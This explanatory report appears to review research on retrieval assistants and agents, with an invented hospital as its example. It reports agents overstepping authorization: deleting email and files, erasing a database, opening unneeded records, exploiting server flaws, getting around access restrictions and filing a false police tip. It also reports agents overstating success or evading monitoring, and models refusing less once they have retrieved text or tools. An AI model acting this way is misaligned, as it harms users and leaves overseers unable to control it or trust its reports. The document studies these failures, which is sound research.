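However, the researchers generated the test questions themselves rather than collecting them from patients. Real patients misspell drug names, leave out which operation they had, and ask about topics outside the 20 covered. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant's performance with real patients is unknown and plan trials to measure it. Their result supports only the narrow claim that a small, well-kept document store can produce very reliable answers to the questions it was built for.

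### Why citations can make things worse

Citations are supposed to let readers catch these errors, which requires the cited passages to be relevant. In Kim and colleagues' study, fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited were relevant. The study also found that 11% of GPT-4o's references and 35% of Llama's came from outside the search. When the researchers looked up a sample of these, they could not confirm the existence of 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's.

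Checking a cited answer also requires someone to open the source. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rated how far they trusted the replies. They used the mouse to check a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or 9.8%. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had taken the links at random from other people's questions. One citation raised trust about as much as five. People seem to behave similarly outside the laboratory. The Pew Research Center analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they very rarely clicked the sources in Google's AI summaries. The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*.

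In a larger experiment with 4,927 US adults, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) found that reference links increased trust in AI-generated search answers by the same amount whether or not the links were valid. Ding and colleagues found that random citations earned less trust than relevant ones, so readers may care somewhat about quality. Still, both experiments suggest that an unopened citation makes a wrong answer look checked. Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues (2026, *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*) call this "apparent transparency". They add that an answer can match its source and still mislead, for example by leaving out opposing evidence.

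Participants in these studies had little at stake, so a doctor deciding on a blood thinner might check the answers more often than they did. But she also has less time, and she may see little reason to check a tool that is usually right.

### Files the reader should not see

A system can also give a correct answer to someone who has no right to see it, and none of these error rates covers that failure. Suppose the hospital indexes its whole shared drive instead of one guideline. The indexing software may run under an account that can open far more files than any one employee can. If the search does not check which files the person asking is allowed to open, a ward clerk with a question about sick leave could receive a summary of a colleague's medical file.

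Applying those permissions, as Microsoft's SharePoint agents do, solves only part of the problem. A disciplinary letter may sit unread in a folder that somebody opened to all staff years ago, because nobody knew it was there. A search by meaning needs no file name, so an ordinary question about the ward can bring the letter up. The clerk's permissions always covered the file, although no one meant her to read it. The chunks are also copies, so closing the folder does not help until the hospital updates the index.

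Telling the model to keep personnel matters confidential is a weak defense, because the letter is already in its input. It is safer for the search software to remove forbidden passages before the model receives anything, and for the hospital to correct the access permissions on its files before indexing them. The hospital can also limit the index to documents the assistant needs, which leaves fewer places for someone to plant misleading text.

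### The person who reads the answer

A disclosure causes harm as soon as the text appears on the screen. The other errors normally cause harm only if a person acts on them, which depends largely on whether that person can recognize the error. A doctor may remember that the waiting time changed last month, but a patient reading the same answer at home has no way to know.

Experts don't always check the output, either. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer with 40 years' experience had used Westlaw's CoCounsel to draft two briefs for the Sixth Circuit, a US appeals court. The briefs cited real cases but included three made-up quotations, and they said the court had reversed a sentencing decision that it had upheld. The lawyer admitted that he had not properly verified the draft. The judges found the errors, refused to pay him for the appeal and removed him from the case. His client's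 appeal had to start again with new briefs. Magesh and colleagues had warned that such errors are harder to spot than invented cases, because anyone who looks up the case will find it.

When an agent acts, the same four errors reach the patient more directly, through its draft order and its message to her.

| Error | What the doctor can notice in the assistant's answer | What the agent does with it |
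|---|---|---|
| Outdated guideline | A one-day wait, with a link to a page that carries an old date | Dates the order a day early and tells the patient to restart then |
| Wrong passage | Advice about stopping the drug, which does not fit her question | Calculates the restart date from the wrong rule |
| Misreading | "Two days", next to a passage that sets three for high-risk patients | Enters a date two days after surgery |
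| Added claim | An extra sentence about a half dose, with no source | Enters half the usual dose |

In the last column, the errors appear as ordinary dates and doses. An order form has no obvious place to show the passage a number came from, so unless the system shows the source, the doctor who signs the form has less information for judging the number than the doctor who read the answer. Portincasa and colleagues recommend that agents in health care record the sources they retrieve and the tools they use, and that a person authorize any action with clinical consequences. The draft order meets this standard if the doctor reads it before signing, but the unapproved message to the patient does not.

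## Does a model refuse harmful requests less often once it can search for itself?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for instructions for a crime, but mostly in plain conversation, with no documents or tools. In most published tests, models refused less often once search results were in their input. Most of the drop seems to come from the retrieved text, which a model also receives in a fixed retrieval assistant. Letting the model search for itself has a smaller and less consistent additional effect.

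### What retrieved text does on its own

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions. It asked each question once with no documents and once through a fixed pipeline that supplied the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, mostly for the worse. The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B, a small open model, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to about 1%.

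The obvious explanation is that Wikipedia contained the harmful information, but this accounts for only a small part of the rise. For 94.7% of the questions, the retrieved paragraphs were safe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with safe paragraphs and 31.5% of the time with unsafe ones, so its overall rate was

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%

The first term contributes about 7.5 of the 9.2 points, so roughly four in five unsafe answers followed safe documents. An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and saw two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as by turning a passage about how police track vehicles into advice on avoiding pursuit. In other cases it added harmful material from its training, even though its instructions limited it to the documents. The researchers suspect that summarizing sources is too unlike the conversations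 in which models learn to refuse.

A later experiment suggests that the effect of safe documents depends on the model. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested five open models on 346 harmful questions, using documents they chose rather than ones a search engine found. All five models gave the most unsafe answers when one of the documents contained the answer. When the documents covered the right topic but lacked the answer, three models gave unsafe answers at about the same rate as with no documents, or a lower one. A fourth model's rate was slightly higher, and only Qwen-2.5-7B's was clearly higher.

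The models behaved most safely with unrelated documents, but this was partly because they often replied that they could not find the information, which is different from declining to help. A system that gives this reply may comply once its search improves.

### Models that run their own searches

In these two studies the model had no say in what it read. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave five models a search tool and let them decide whether to use it. They built one agent that searched Wikipedia and two that searched the web. For comparison, they also tested versions of the four open models from which other developers had stripped the tendency to refuse. These are some of the refusal rates:

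| Test and model | Alone | Alone, refusals stripped out | Wikipedia search | Web search (two agents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bias test, Gemma3-4B | 96% | 75% | 52% | 46%, 53% |
| First bias test, GPT-4o-mini | 91% | Not tested | 84% | 70%, 79% |
| First harm test, Gemma3-4B | 98% | 75% | 79% | 78%, 83% |
| First harm test, Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 6% | 68% | 55%, 82% |
| First harm test, GPT-4o-mini | 96% | Not tested | 85% | 85%, 89% |

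Gemma's largest drop is on the bias test, but that result is harder to interpret. One question asks whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries, and a system that answers by looking up employment statistics has not obviously done anything unsafe. The refusal score is also doubtful here, since the stripped version of another model, Mistral, still "refused" 93% of the questions. The harm test, which has 200 unsafe requests on subjects such as violence and fraud, is better evidence. GPT-4o-mini's refusals fell by 7 to 11 points on that test.

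Yu and colleagues write that safety-trained models with search often behave less safely than models without search that have been stripped of their safety training. In their main experiment, the refusal rates support this only on the bias tests. On both harm tests, the stripped version of each model refused least. In an appendix, they describe an exception. When Llama 3.2 could search by meaning, as most retrieval assistants do, it refused 68% of the requests on the first harm test, compared with 97% without search and 78% for the stripped version.

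The researchers also tried safety prompts that told the agent to consider ethical problems before searching and to check its answer afterwards. These helped, but unevenly. On the first bias test, one of Gemma's web agents recovered from 46% to 82%, while its Wikipedia agent rose only from 52% to 63%. On the first harm test, GPT-4o-mini's two web agents reached 90% and 94%, close to the model's original rate, but its Wikipedia agent fell from 85% to 76%.

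Another appendix covers agents that could do more than search. On the first harm test, a model alone refused 97% of requests, a web-search agent refused 88%, and an agent that could also run code, manage files and use email refused 85%. Operator, an OpenAI product that acts on the user's behalf, refused 79%, but autonomy alone may not explain this last drop, because Operator is a finished product with instructions that the researchers did not write. Their separate safety score, which runs from 1 to 5 (safest), did not fall steadily as autonomy grew. It was 4.95 for the model alone, 4.72 for the agent that could only search and 4.91 for the agent with many tools.

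A small model graded all of these answers, and the researchers checked it against human judgment on only 50 examples per category. A bigger problem for the question of autonomy is that the agents differed from the plain models in three ways at once: they had new text to read, fetched it themselves, and worked under instructions that emphasized completing a task.

### The same page, pasted or fetched

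The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and used stored copies, so that every version of the test contained the same text. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). These are the averages for eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters:

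| Version | What happens | Mean harm |
|---|---|---|
| No page | The model receives only the request | 1.80 |
| Pasted | The page is already in the input, as in a retrieval assistant | 2.47 |
| Fetched | The request comes with a web address, and the model calls a tool to open the page before it answers | 2.66 |
| Separated | The model fetches the page in response to a harmless message, and the harmful request follows in the next one | 2.44 |

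Fetching raised the score by 0.86 over no page at all, and pasting raised it by 0.67. So the share of the increase that appeared without any tool call was

0.67 / 0.86 ≈ 0.78

The remaining difference of 0.19 is small and does not hold for every model. Fetching scored higher than pasting in five of the eight models. In the other three, pasting scored slightly higher, though not by a statistically significant amount. The test also leaves out how an agent chooses its sources, because the researchers supplied the address.

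Even this small gap may not come from the tool call. Only the versions with a tool included instructions to call the tool first, then use the result to answer the request, and to be "direct and efficient". Those instructions alone could discourage refusal. Nawal and colleagues did rule out another explanation, the special formatting that surrounds a tool's output. When they added that formatting to the pasted page, fetching still scored higher in eight of nine models.

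The comparison between "fetched" and "separated" is cleaner, since both versions had the tool and its instructions. Models scored 0.22 higher on average when they fetched the page in the same step as the harmful request, and seven of the eight models scored higher. Nawal and colleagues call this "commitment bias", meaning that a model becomes less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has acted on it by fetching the page. The extra turn in the separated version, which may have given the model a second chance to refuse, does not explain the whole difference. When the researchers added a harmless exchange before the usual request, the score fell by only 0.10, about a third of the effect in that experiment.

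Their checks do not exclude the possibility that the harmful request has less influence on the answer in the fetched version because an entire web page comes between them. In both the pasted and the separated versions, the request is the last thing in the input before the model answers. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, offers some support for this explanation, as repeating the original request and image just before the final answer partly restored refusals.

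If position is the cause, developers could reduce the problem by reordering the input, without removing the tool. Separating fetching from answering may also improve ordinary answers. In a trivia test with seven models, accuracy was 85.0% when the fetch came first and 68.5% when the model fetched and answered in one step.

### Why a page that warns against something can help a user do it

Models gave more harmful responses even when the pages they fetched contained material against the user's request, such as safety warnings or a rebuttal of a false claim, which should make a refusal easier. The mean harm score was 2.25 with these pages, compared with 1.80 with no page. The score rose in seven of the eight models, and the rise was statistically reliable in five.

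In one case, a model refused to write a threatening message, but wrote it after fetching an emergency-planning page on how to respond to such threats. The page contained no example to copy. Nawal and colleagues think that a page on the subject brings out related knowledge the model already has, whether the page is for or against the harm. In two Qwen models they examined more closely, they found that almost 90% of the three-word sequences in the harmful answers did not appear on the page.

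They also measured how likely the smaller of these models was to begin its reply with a refusal. The probability was 83% with no page and 18% with a warning page. When they rewrote the page to remove words about the harmful subject but kept the warnings, the probability rose back to 65%. These figures come from 50 requests on which the effect had already appeared, so they help show how the effect might work but exaggerate its usual size.

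Unrelated pages did not have this effect. Harm averaged 1.72 when the model fetched a page on another subject, slightly below the score for no page. The tool instructions were still present, so this is evidence against the idea that they alone weaken refusals. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model asked to answer "based on the content" of an irrelevant page may decline for lack of material, as Indira Saravanan and Fraser saw.

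The finding matters for places like the invented hospital, whose documents are full of warnings about dangerous doses and combinations. These documents are not harmful, so removing harmful documents from the index would not solve the problem. A safety filter flagged 19% of the warning pages when it read only the web pages, and 97% of the harmful requests when it read only the requests. Screening what users ask therefore seems more promising than screening what the system reads, at least when the user states a harmful aim openly.

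### A written refusal does not always stop the tool call

When a retrieval assistant refuses in its reply, the refusal is complete, but an agent can refuse in its reply and still make the tool call. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), a follow-up study, tested whether seven open models would fetch a page for a harmful request. Depending on the model, they did so for 8% to 90% of the requests. They fetched the same page 95% to 100% of the time when the user only wanted a summary, so the models did distinguish between the two kinds of request. But about a third of the harmful calls came with a written refusal, so someone who read only those replies would have assumed that the model had fetched nothing.

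A harmful call does little damage if the tool can only read, but if the tool sends messages or makes payments, the harm may be done before the model refuses. Safety warnings in the prompt or the tool's description cut harmful calls by 14 percentage points on average. With both warnings, models still made the call for 6% to 72% of harmful requests. Mistral-7B rarely called the tool for harmful requests, but when it didn't, it gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge 64.5% of the time.

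*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with tools that take actions, in simulated settings from finance, health care, education and law. Each model received harmful requests in plain chat and then similar requests with tools available. Fixed rules rather than a model's judgment determined whether a call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected patient data or left a required approval blank. Among requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call once it had tools. A prompt with explicit safety rules reduced that share from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B and from 25% to 23% for Mistral-7B. Unlike the chat requests, the requests with tools named the tool to use, which may have made compliance more likely.

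Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, dealt with that problem by keeping each request the same and changing the conditions around it one at a time. These are the refusal rates for three of their eight models:

| Model | Plain chat | Agent-style instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in words | Told to call a tool |
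|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 92% | 86% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 98% | 89% | 79% |

Agent-style instructions alone made little difference. Refusals fell in all eight models once tools were visible, and fell further when the prompt told the model to act. The tests involved no retrieved pages, so retrieved text cannot be the only cause of weaker refusals. Because a judge model scored the chat replies while software checked for particular tool calls in the other conditions, the exact size of each change is less certain than its direction.

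### Larger and newer models

Many of these models are small or old, and the effect is smaller in larger models. Yu and colleagues tested four sizes of Gemma, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. On the first harm test, Wikipedia search reduced refusals by 31 points in the smallest model and 6 points in the largest. On the second, which used tasks designed for web agents, it reduced refusals by 58 points in the smallest and still by 21 in the largest.

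Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nawal and colleagues gave warning pages to five closed models and to DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public. Excluding requests for copyrighted text, harm scores rose in all six. The rise was less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. The five closed models also did worse when they fetched and answered in one step than when the steps were separate, but DeepSeek-V3 did better in one step. A small difference in the average score can come with a larger difference in serious failures. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the average differed by only 0.26, but the share of harmful answers was 11.7% in one step and 4.3% with separate steps.

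More recent results suggest that the problem persists. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) used simulated tools to test models that were at the frontier in February 2026, and all of them showed a gap between refusing in text and refusing to act. In the October follow-up by Nawal and colleagues, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched pages for 21% to 44% of harmful requests. Neither study compares a pasted page with a fetched one. The estimate that fetching adds 0.19 points comes from eight open models, none close to the strongest available at the end of 2026.

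## What new failures appear when a system takes many steps?

A retrieval assistant searches once and answers once, but an agent may take fifty steps on the same case. Any of those steps can introduce a mistake that later steps build on. The model also has to judge at each step whether its next action is something the user asked for, and it can get this wrong even when nobody is trying to trick it.

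### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that it completes *n* steps without a mistake is then

*p*ⁿ

If the hospital's agent gets 99% of its steps right, its mistakes are independent, and it needs 50 steps to restart a patient's blood thinner, the chance that it gets all 50 right is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, so it would make at least one mistake for about four patients in ten.

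Agents can often repair their mistakes, though. If the ordering software rejects a dose as too high, the agent can reread the laboratory result. If it repairs 80% of its errors, the share of steps that leave an uncorrected error falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of completing 50 steps without one rises to 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90. An uncorrected error then becomes more likely than not after about 350 steps, instead of 69.

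Assuming independence simplifies the arithmetic but is unrealistic. If the agent misreads a kidney test at step 5, it will probably get the dose wrong at step 30 too. The 80% figure is optimistic for the same reason. An agent that checks its order against its own notes will find that they agree, because both contain the same wrong number.

Dependence can also work in the other direction, because mistakes tend to cluster in hard cases. Suppose the agent never errs on simple patients, who make up half the ward, and errs on 2% of steps with complicated ones. Its average error rate is still 1%, but the share of runs with no mistake is now

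(1 + 0.98⁵⁰) / 2 ≈ 0.68

This is better than the 0.61 from the simple formula, but the figure is only 0.36 for complicated patients, who most need the agent to be right. A hospital that knew only the average would overestimate the figure for these patients and underestimate it for the others.

### Steps that cannot be undone

The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Most of the hospital agent's steps only read something, and a mistake there costs a little time if the agent catches it. A wrong message to the patient is much harder to put right. Expected harm takes this into account:

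expected harm = Σ *q*ᵢ · (1 − *r*ᵢ) · *c*ᵢ

Here *q*ᵢ is the chance of a mistake at step *i*, *r*ᵢ is the chance that someone or something repairs it before it has an effect, and *c*ᵢ is the cost if nobody does. Suppose that every step has a 1% chance of a mistake. For 49 of the steps, the agent repairs 80% of mistakes, and each of the others costs 1 unit. For the message, there is no repair and a mistake costs 1,000 units:

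49 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 1 + 1 × 0.01 × 1 × 1,000 ≈ 0.1 + 10

The message accounts for 99% of the expected harm, and would still account for half if a wrong message did only 10 units of harm. These harm values are invented, but when harm is this concentrated, a hospital could make the other 49 steps perfect and be barely safer. Having a doctor read the message before it is sent could remove most of the risk.

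Whether a mistake can be repaired may depend on factors unrelated to the model, such as where backups are stored. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 case in which a coding agent erased the live database of the company PocketOS. The backup was on the same storage volume, so the agent erased that too.

### How long a task can models finish?

Models that make occasional mistakes can still complete long tasks, which suggests that errors do not simply pile up. The evidence comes from METR, an organization that tests the capabilities of AI systems. METR reports a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, so a 10-hour task may take the model much less time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving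 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, most of which involve software, the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

Models could not do a day's skilled work without either making very few mistakes or repairing most of them. But a horizon at 50% success also means that half the attempts fail, and few organizations would accept that from an agent working unattended. As a rough illustration, assume that the chance of failure is the same for every hour of task length. The chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then

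0.5^(*t*/27)

The horizon shrinks from 27 hours to about 9 hours for 80% success, and to about 23 minutes for 99% success. This assumes the same unrealistic independence as before, so the exact numbers mean little. But the horizon at high reliability is certainly shorter than the headline figure.

The horizons are also uncertain because they depend on estimates of how long people take. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the estimates of human time were all wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's method leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

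METR's result also applies only partly to the hospital. An agent that writes software can easily fix its mistakes because it can run the program, see that it fails and try again, but an agent that sends a patient the wrong date gets no comparable signal that it made an error.

### The same task, run again

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails at random or keeps failing on the same tasks. To test this, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran each of 24 agents three times on each of 30 tasks in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. Each agent was a particular combination of model, reasoning setting and harness. A run counted as a safe completion if the agent finished the task without doing anything the researchers had listed as outside its authorization.

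Agents completed the task safely in 75.7% of single runs. If the runs had been independent, an agent would have succeeded all three times in

0.757³ ≈ 43%

of cases. The real figure was 63.6%. Failures therefore clustered: an agent that failed a task once was likely to fail it again. Running a failed job a second time is then less useful than it seems, and a test that leaves out a troublesome situation will miss the failure however often someone repeats it.

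Some failures appear in only some runs, which makes them easy to miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a cybersecurity exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses for general release. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise five times would have about a 31% chance of seeing no such actions.

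### An instruction that disappeared

The cybersecurity exercise was unusual, but agents also exceed their instructions on ordinary tasks. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, wrote on X that an agent had started deleting her email without permission. She was using OpenClaw, open-source software that runs a personal agent on the user's own computer. She had asked the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

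The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue said her real inbox was so large that the harness had to "compact" the conversation, replacing the earlier part with a shorter summary to fit within the model's input limit, and that the summary left out her instruction to wait. This is her own diagnosis, but it fits the gap between authorization and permissions, because the agent could still delete email after the instruction was lost.

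A retrieval assistant can also lose an instruction in a long conversation, and might then give a longer answer than the user wanted. Yue's agent lost the instruction that limited it to giving advice rather than taking action.

### Measuring how often agents overstep

Zhang, Li and colleagues built a test called AuthorizationBench to measure this kind of failure. They started with 44 documented cases of agents going beyond what their users asked, taken from news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They varied these cases to create 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel, finance and health care. Each task has an instruction, a definition of success, and a list of actions that the instruction does not authorize. In one task, the user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult an online forum. One agent completed this task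 and reported the correct fix, but it had first posted the user's sensitive code in a forum reply, and nobody had authorized it to post from the user's account.

Every task puts some pressure on the agent to overstep. The researchers list 14 kinds of pressure, 12 of which involve no attacker. Here are five of these, with examples for the invented hospital:

| Pressure | How it could arise |
|---|---|
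| Vague scope | The doctor asks the agent to "sort out her medication" without naming the blood thinner |
| Expired instruction | A note from last week tells the agent to copy every order to a doctor who has since left the ward |
| Too much material | A very long patient record crowds out the instruction not to message the patient |
| Tempting neighboring task | While in the ordering system, the agent sees that another patient's prescription has run out |
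| Inconvenient proper route | The approved form has six pages, but the agent can also edit the record directly |

The researchers ran all 286 tasks with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 trajectories. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of them. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the trajectories. A person independently labeled 100 of them and agreed with the model's verdict on overstepping in 97.

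An agent can complete its task and still overstep its authorization. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed, almost the same as the overall rate, and there was no correlation between completing tasks and overstepping across the 24 combinations. A company therefore could not tell from task completion alone whether an agent had overstepped.

More reasoning did not help on average either. The rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But with more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. More reasoning can help a model notice a limit, but it can also help the model find a way to the goal that the user never considered. Zhang, Li and colleagues did not test which of these happened.

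Agents overstepped almost as often when the action would cause direct harm, such as a loss of money or privacy, as when it would not. In 91 pairs of otherwise similar tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause such harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What the 19.2% means

Zhang, Li and colleagues drew their tasks from cases in which agents had already gone wrong, and each task contains a temptation to overstep. They also left every forbidden action technically possible to see whether the agent would take it, whereas a company might block many of those actions with permissions. A user should therefore not expect an agent to overstep on one of every five ordinary errands, although the researchers come close to saying so.

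Of the 286 tasks, 118 contain malicious text meant to mislead the agent. In 87 matched pairs, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than under malicious text (17.6%), so attacks do not explain the rate of overstepping.

In other respects the test could miss failures. The judge checked only for the actions on each task's list, so it would have missed any unauthorized action that wasn't listed. Runs also ended after about five minutes or 35 turns, which left little time for an instruction to get lost, as Yue's did.

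Evidence from real use suggests that tests of this type tend to exaggerate how badly agents behave. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's agent safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six behaved worse in the tests. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analyzed 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. Some of these agents had merged code into a project's main version without authorization. The 2% figures can't be compared directly with the 19.2% because they measure different behavior, but the coding sessions show that serious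 overstepping also happens outside tests.

### Does asking the user help?

In AuthorizationBench, agents could contact a simulated user at any time, and did so before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area.

This is a correlation, and asking may not have caused all of the difference. The researchers did not assign some agents to ask and others not to, so whatever makes an agent cautious in a particular run could lead it both to ask questions and to stay within its instructions. The timing of the questions could bias the comparison in the other direction. In 68% of the 313 runs in which the agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it made contact only after its first overstep, too late to prevent it. Most of these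 runs still counted as runs with a question, which makes asking look less effective than it might be. The true effect could therefore be smaller or larger than the gap suggests.

Claude Sonnet 5 asked questions in 45.6% of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in only 8.3%, yet Sonnet's overall rate of overstepping was only about two percentage points lower. The content and timing of an agent's questions probably matter more than their number.

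The simulated user was also more reliable than most real users. It answered every time and refused any forbidden action the agent proposed, whereas people who get many approval prompts may stop reading them.

### Reading more than the task needs

An agent can also overstep without changing anything, by opening records that its task does not require. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this in eight areas that involve private data, including banking and health care. The agent had six tools in each area. If a bank customer asks to check a balance, one call to the balance tool is enough, but an agent might also open the customer's transaction history and card details. Each of the test's 720 requests comes with a minimal set of tools that would answer it, so software can count the unnecessary calls without a model as judge.

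All seven models tested called more tools than necessary, with an average of about 0.7 extra calls per request. The ratio of actual to necessary calls ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3 also left out necessary calls more often than any other model, so its low ratio is less impressive than it looks.

Wording had the largest effect. Each request had a precise, a moderate and a vague version, all of which needed the same tools. Models made almost exactly the minimum number of tool calls for precise requests, but 2.7 times as many as necessary for vague ones.

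Zhang, Wan and colleagues offer a simple account of why this happens. Suppose a missed tool costs *c*⁻, because the answer is incomplete, and an unnecessary call costs *c*⁺. An agent that wants to keep its expected cost low should then call a tool whenever the chance that it is necessary is greater than

τ = *c*⁺ / (*c*⁻ + *c*⁺)

If an incomplete answer seems nine times as bad as an unnecessary call, τ is 0.1, and the agent opens any record with more than a 10% chance of being useful. A vague request makes more records seem potentially useful, so more of them pass the threshold. The researchers offer this as an interpretation of their results and do not claim that models perform such a calculation. The interpretation fits another of their findings, that making the models' choices more or less random had little effect on the number of extra calls.

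Their standard is strict because it counts a tool as needed only if it follows from the user's literal words, and a customer who asks a vague question may welcome a fuller answer. Still, human raters considered most of the extra calls unwanted or neutral, especially when the request was precise. In a hospital, each extra call may open a part of a patient's record that the agent had no reason to see.

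Giving the model an exact list of the tools it could use substantially cut the extra calls without making it miss necessary ones. But someone has to write that list before the agent starts, when its plan is still unknown, the difficulty Wei and Xiong described. The researchers' alternative, SelfAudit, requires no list. The model justifies each planned call by reference to the request, and the system drops unjustified calls before they run. SelfAudit reduced the exposure of unnecessary private data by 43%. Asking for justifications without dropping any calls did little.

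### What happens when nobody states the limits

Besides telling an agent precisely what to do, a user can say what it may not touch. Qu and colleagues tested how much these limits matter for coding agents, which can delete files and run programs on a developer's computer. They wrote two versions of each of 76 harmless tasks, identical except that only one included a passage stating what the user consented to.

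In one example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old backup file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five files when running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These are the shares of tasks in which Claude Code took at least one action outside its authorization, with three different models:

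| Model | Limits stated | Limits left out |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The jump from 0.0% to 17.1%, or 13 of 76 tasks, is the best-known result and close to the largest effect anyone should expect. When Qu and colleagues also varied other features of the tasks, such as the style of the request and the number of distracting files, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points. Results on the small set were also unstable. A repeat of the MiniMax test without the stated limits gave 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

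The result is still a warning for test designers. When the prompt spells out the limits, passing the test shows only that the agent can follow stated limits. Users rarely state them, so in practice the agent has to infer them from context, which is harder.

The harness made a bigger difference than the stated limits. On a larger set of 500 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks before it continues. Qu and colleagues had turned off Claude Code's own permission checks, so the 27.7% figure does not describe the product with those checks on. In AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped in 18.1% of OpenHands runs, hardly less than in the other two harnesses. The two tests used different tasks, tools and settings. Their OpenHands results probably differ because the protection depends on how often a harness is set up to stop and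 ask, which can vary between installations.

The software that scored these runs was somewhat too strict. A person checked 50 of the runs and found that about a quarter of those the software had flagged were acceptable. All of these false alarms came from one type of task.

### The false police tip

Even a user who states limits can leave something out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several occasions when the company's own tests affected real websites. In some, Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required payment or an access token. In others, a model submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone.

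One of those forms was a Philadelphia police form for public tips about an unsolved murder. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On the page with the police form, the model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, then submitted the form. The model had seen nothing, and the page did not contain a description.

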